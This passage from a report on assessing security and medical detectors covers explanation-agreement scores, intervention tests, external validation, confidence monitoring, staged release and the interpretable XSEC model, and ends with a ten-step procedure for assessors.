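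When an alarm-only detector has serious consequences, as in a hospital or a water plant, agreement is best used as **one item in a wider safety argument**. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured rationale for believing that a system will avoid unacceptable outcomes, which the operator keeps checking while the system is in use. One claim might be that an X-ray classifier doesn't depend on text markers. The main evidence would be an intervention test showing that removing the markers leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged, and an agreement score could be supporting evidence. The assessor shouldn't let a good agreement score make up for a failed intervention test.

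### What the alternatives find and what they cost

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement score | An unsuspected shortcut outside the marked region | Bad reasoning inside the region, or a fault the map doesn't show | Marking the regions |
| Intervention test | Whether a chosen feature affects the output | Features nobody thought to change | Making realistic edits |
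| External validation | Failure in a new place or period | The cause of a failure, and attacks nobody has tried | Collecting and labelling new data |
| Confidence monitoring | Outputs that are more likely to be wrong | Confident errors | Little computation, but some local labels |
| Staged release | Failures in real use, before they affect everyone | Rare attacks, and attackers who adapt later | Slower release and expert review |
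| Interpretable model | Which features the model uses, and sometimes how | Whether those features are valid evidence | Development time and possibly accuracy |

An intervention test is usually the most direct way to investigate a suspected shortcut, and it needs no attribution method. For `path_name`, an assessor could run CodeBERT on two edited versions of the function, one with the `strcpy` on line 14 fixed and one with the harmless `memcpy` replaced but the overflow left in place. If CodeBERT flags the first version but not the second, it is responding to the wrong call.

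External validation can find a failure that nobody has a theory about. It also tests the cut-off, which caused the missed edema cases at Stanford. Recall can rise at a new site. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, the transformer detected 70% of partly collapsed lungs at Stanford, compared with 50% at the hospital that supplied the training data.

Confidence monitoring continues after release. Chapagai and colleagues recommend it because confidence helped identify wrong flags at every site. A flag with low confidence can still be correct, so a hospital would do better to send those cases to a doctor than to ignore them. In security, an attacker may be able to craft an input that the detector confidently classifies as harmless.

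Operators can also watch for changes in the data. Chapagai and colleagues found that the convolutional network's heatmaps were less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. A change like this could warn a hospital that something is different, but it wouldn't show whether the outputs had become less reliable. For classifiers that screen the prompts and responses of language models, *Regime-Conditional Verification* proposes an added layer that estimates whether each decision is correct. These estimates can reveal a change without new labels.

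In a staged release, the operator might first run the detector without acting on its alarms, then act on them for a small share of inputs. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive each day, ten of which are attacks. After two weeks there will have been 140 attacks, enough to estimate a recall of 90% to within about five percentage points. But to count the attacks the detector missed, someone has to find them among nearly 140,000 inputs. Attackers also may not study the detector until it is in full use.

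### Models with built-in explanations

Another option is to build the detector so that people can see how it works. In 2019, Rudin proposed that nobody use a black-box model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that under this rule, black-box models would rarely, if ever, be deployed for high-stakes decisions. The rule requires developers to look for an interpretable model, whereas an agreement threshold lets them keep a black box if its map matches ground truth closely enough.

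XSEC is a recent attempt to build a security detector with its own explanations. It reads a list of measurements, such as the number of links on a web page. During training, it learns ten masks for each class, each of which selects a few of the measurements, and a typical pattern, or prototype, for each mask. A small neural network $f$ encodes the selected measurements, and XSEC compares the result with the prototype $\mathbf{p}_j$:

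$$s_j = \log\frac{d_j + 1}{d_j + \varepsilon}, \qquad d_j = \lVert f(\mathbf{x} \odot \mathbf{m}_j) - \mathbf{p}_j \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the input, $\mathbf{m}_j$ is the mask, $\odot$ multiplies them one measurement at a time, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A closer match gives a higher score $s_j$. XSEC predicts the class from these scores alone. To explain the prediction, it adds up the masks of the best matches for that class, weighted by their scores. If the two best matches score 2 and 1, a measurement selected by both masks gets 3, and one selected only by the first gets 2.

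The masks stay the same for every input, so if they all give a measurement a weight of exactly zero, it can never affect the verdict. An assessor can confirm this by reading the masks. No heatmap of an ordinary network guarantees this. The explanation is less exact about the measurements a mask selects, because it weights them equally even if the encoder ignores some of them.

Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) tested XSEC on five security datasets in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*. It averaged 97.3% accuracy and nearly matched ordinary neural networks on two of the datasets. On phishing websites, however, its false positive rate was 7.1%, compared with 3.8% and 3.1% for two ordinary networks. A filter checking 10,000 legitimate pages a day would block 710 of them with XSEC and 380 or 310 with the others. Whether this counts as similar accuracy under Rudin's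 rule depends on who has to deal with the false alarms.

Some of that drawback comes from a design choice, the number of prototypes per class. With 20 instead of ten, the false positive rate on phishing sites fell to 5.6%, but the explanations scored worse on faithfulness tests. Built-in explanations weren't always the most faithful, either. When Shreekumar and colleagues randomised the features each method ranked highest, occlusion did best.

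XSEC can also learn a shortcut. In the network intrusion data, it relied heavily on the minimum "time to live", a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through. The value was 31 for most harmless traffic and often higher for attacks, such as 254. Shreekumar and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern is specific to the dataset. The sender chooses the counter's starting value, so an attacker could probably imitate harmless traffic. XSEC misclassified one attack because its value was low and one harmless connection because its value was 254.

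XSEC's explanations made the problem easy to see, ranking the counter among the top three features in two correctly classified examples. LIME ranked it 10th and 31st and SHAP ranked it 8th and 10th, but they were applied to a different network, which may have relied on it less. XSEC's explanation could prompt a developer to investigate the counter, but they would still have to remove it and retrain the detector to find out how much accuracy had depended on it.

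### A procedure for an assessor

Jia and colleagues recommend that factories using image classifiers for inspection decide what an explanation is for and check the model's performance before testing its heatmaps. An assessor of a security or medical detector could follow a similar order:

1. **Define the decision.** Write down what the detector is meant to detect, where people will use it, what attackers can change, and what system it would replace. Estimate the losses from deploying a faulty detector and from withholding a sound one.
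2. **Look for shortcuts in the data.** Compare the sources of harmful and harmless examples, remove near-copies, check a sample of labels, and see how well a very simple classifier does.
3. **Test performance on outside data.** Use a new hospital, a later period or another source, and adjust the cut-off on a separate local sample first. For code, include patched versions of vulnerable functions. If the detector does badly, withhold it whatever its agreement score.
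4. **Separate locations from alarms.** If users will act on a marked location, compare the marks with expert regions and apply a threshold based on how people will use them. If the detector only raises an alarm, use agreement to guide further tests.
5. **Fix the agreement test in advance.** Choose the annotations, explanation method, scaling, formula and treatment of missed inputs before seeing any results. Keep the test inputs hidden from the developer, and ask whether the developer trained the detector to improve its explanations.
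6. **Check the explanation method.** Randomise the model's weights, and train a copy of the detector on a planted feature that it has to use. If the method can't find that feature, leave the agreement score out of the decision.
7. **Compute the score with its baselines.** Report it beside the scores of a uniform map and a simple rule, such as always highlighting the longest line. Look at the individual scores as well as the mean, and have an expert review the annotations for the lowest ones.
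8. **Run intervention tests, even if the score is high.** Change the marked evidence, the features that the maps highlight, and any other features that attackers or a new site might change. If removing the real evidence leaves the output unchanged, check for duplicate evidence before blaming a shortcut. If an irrelevant change reverses many outputs, send the detector back to its developer.
9. **Decide and record why.** Compare deployment with keeping the current system, using the losses from the first step. State which claims rest on intervention tests or outside data and which rest only on explanations.
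10. **Release the detector in stages.** Have experts check a random sample of its outputs, including inputs it didn't flag, and send uncertain cases to a person. Repeat the relevant tests after retraining, after a change in the data, or when someone finds a new way to evade the detector.
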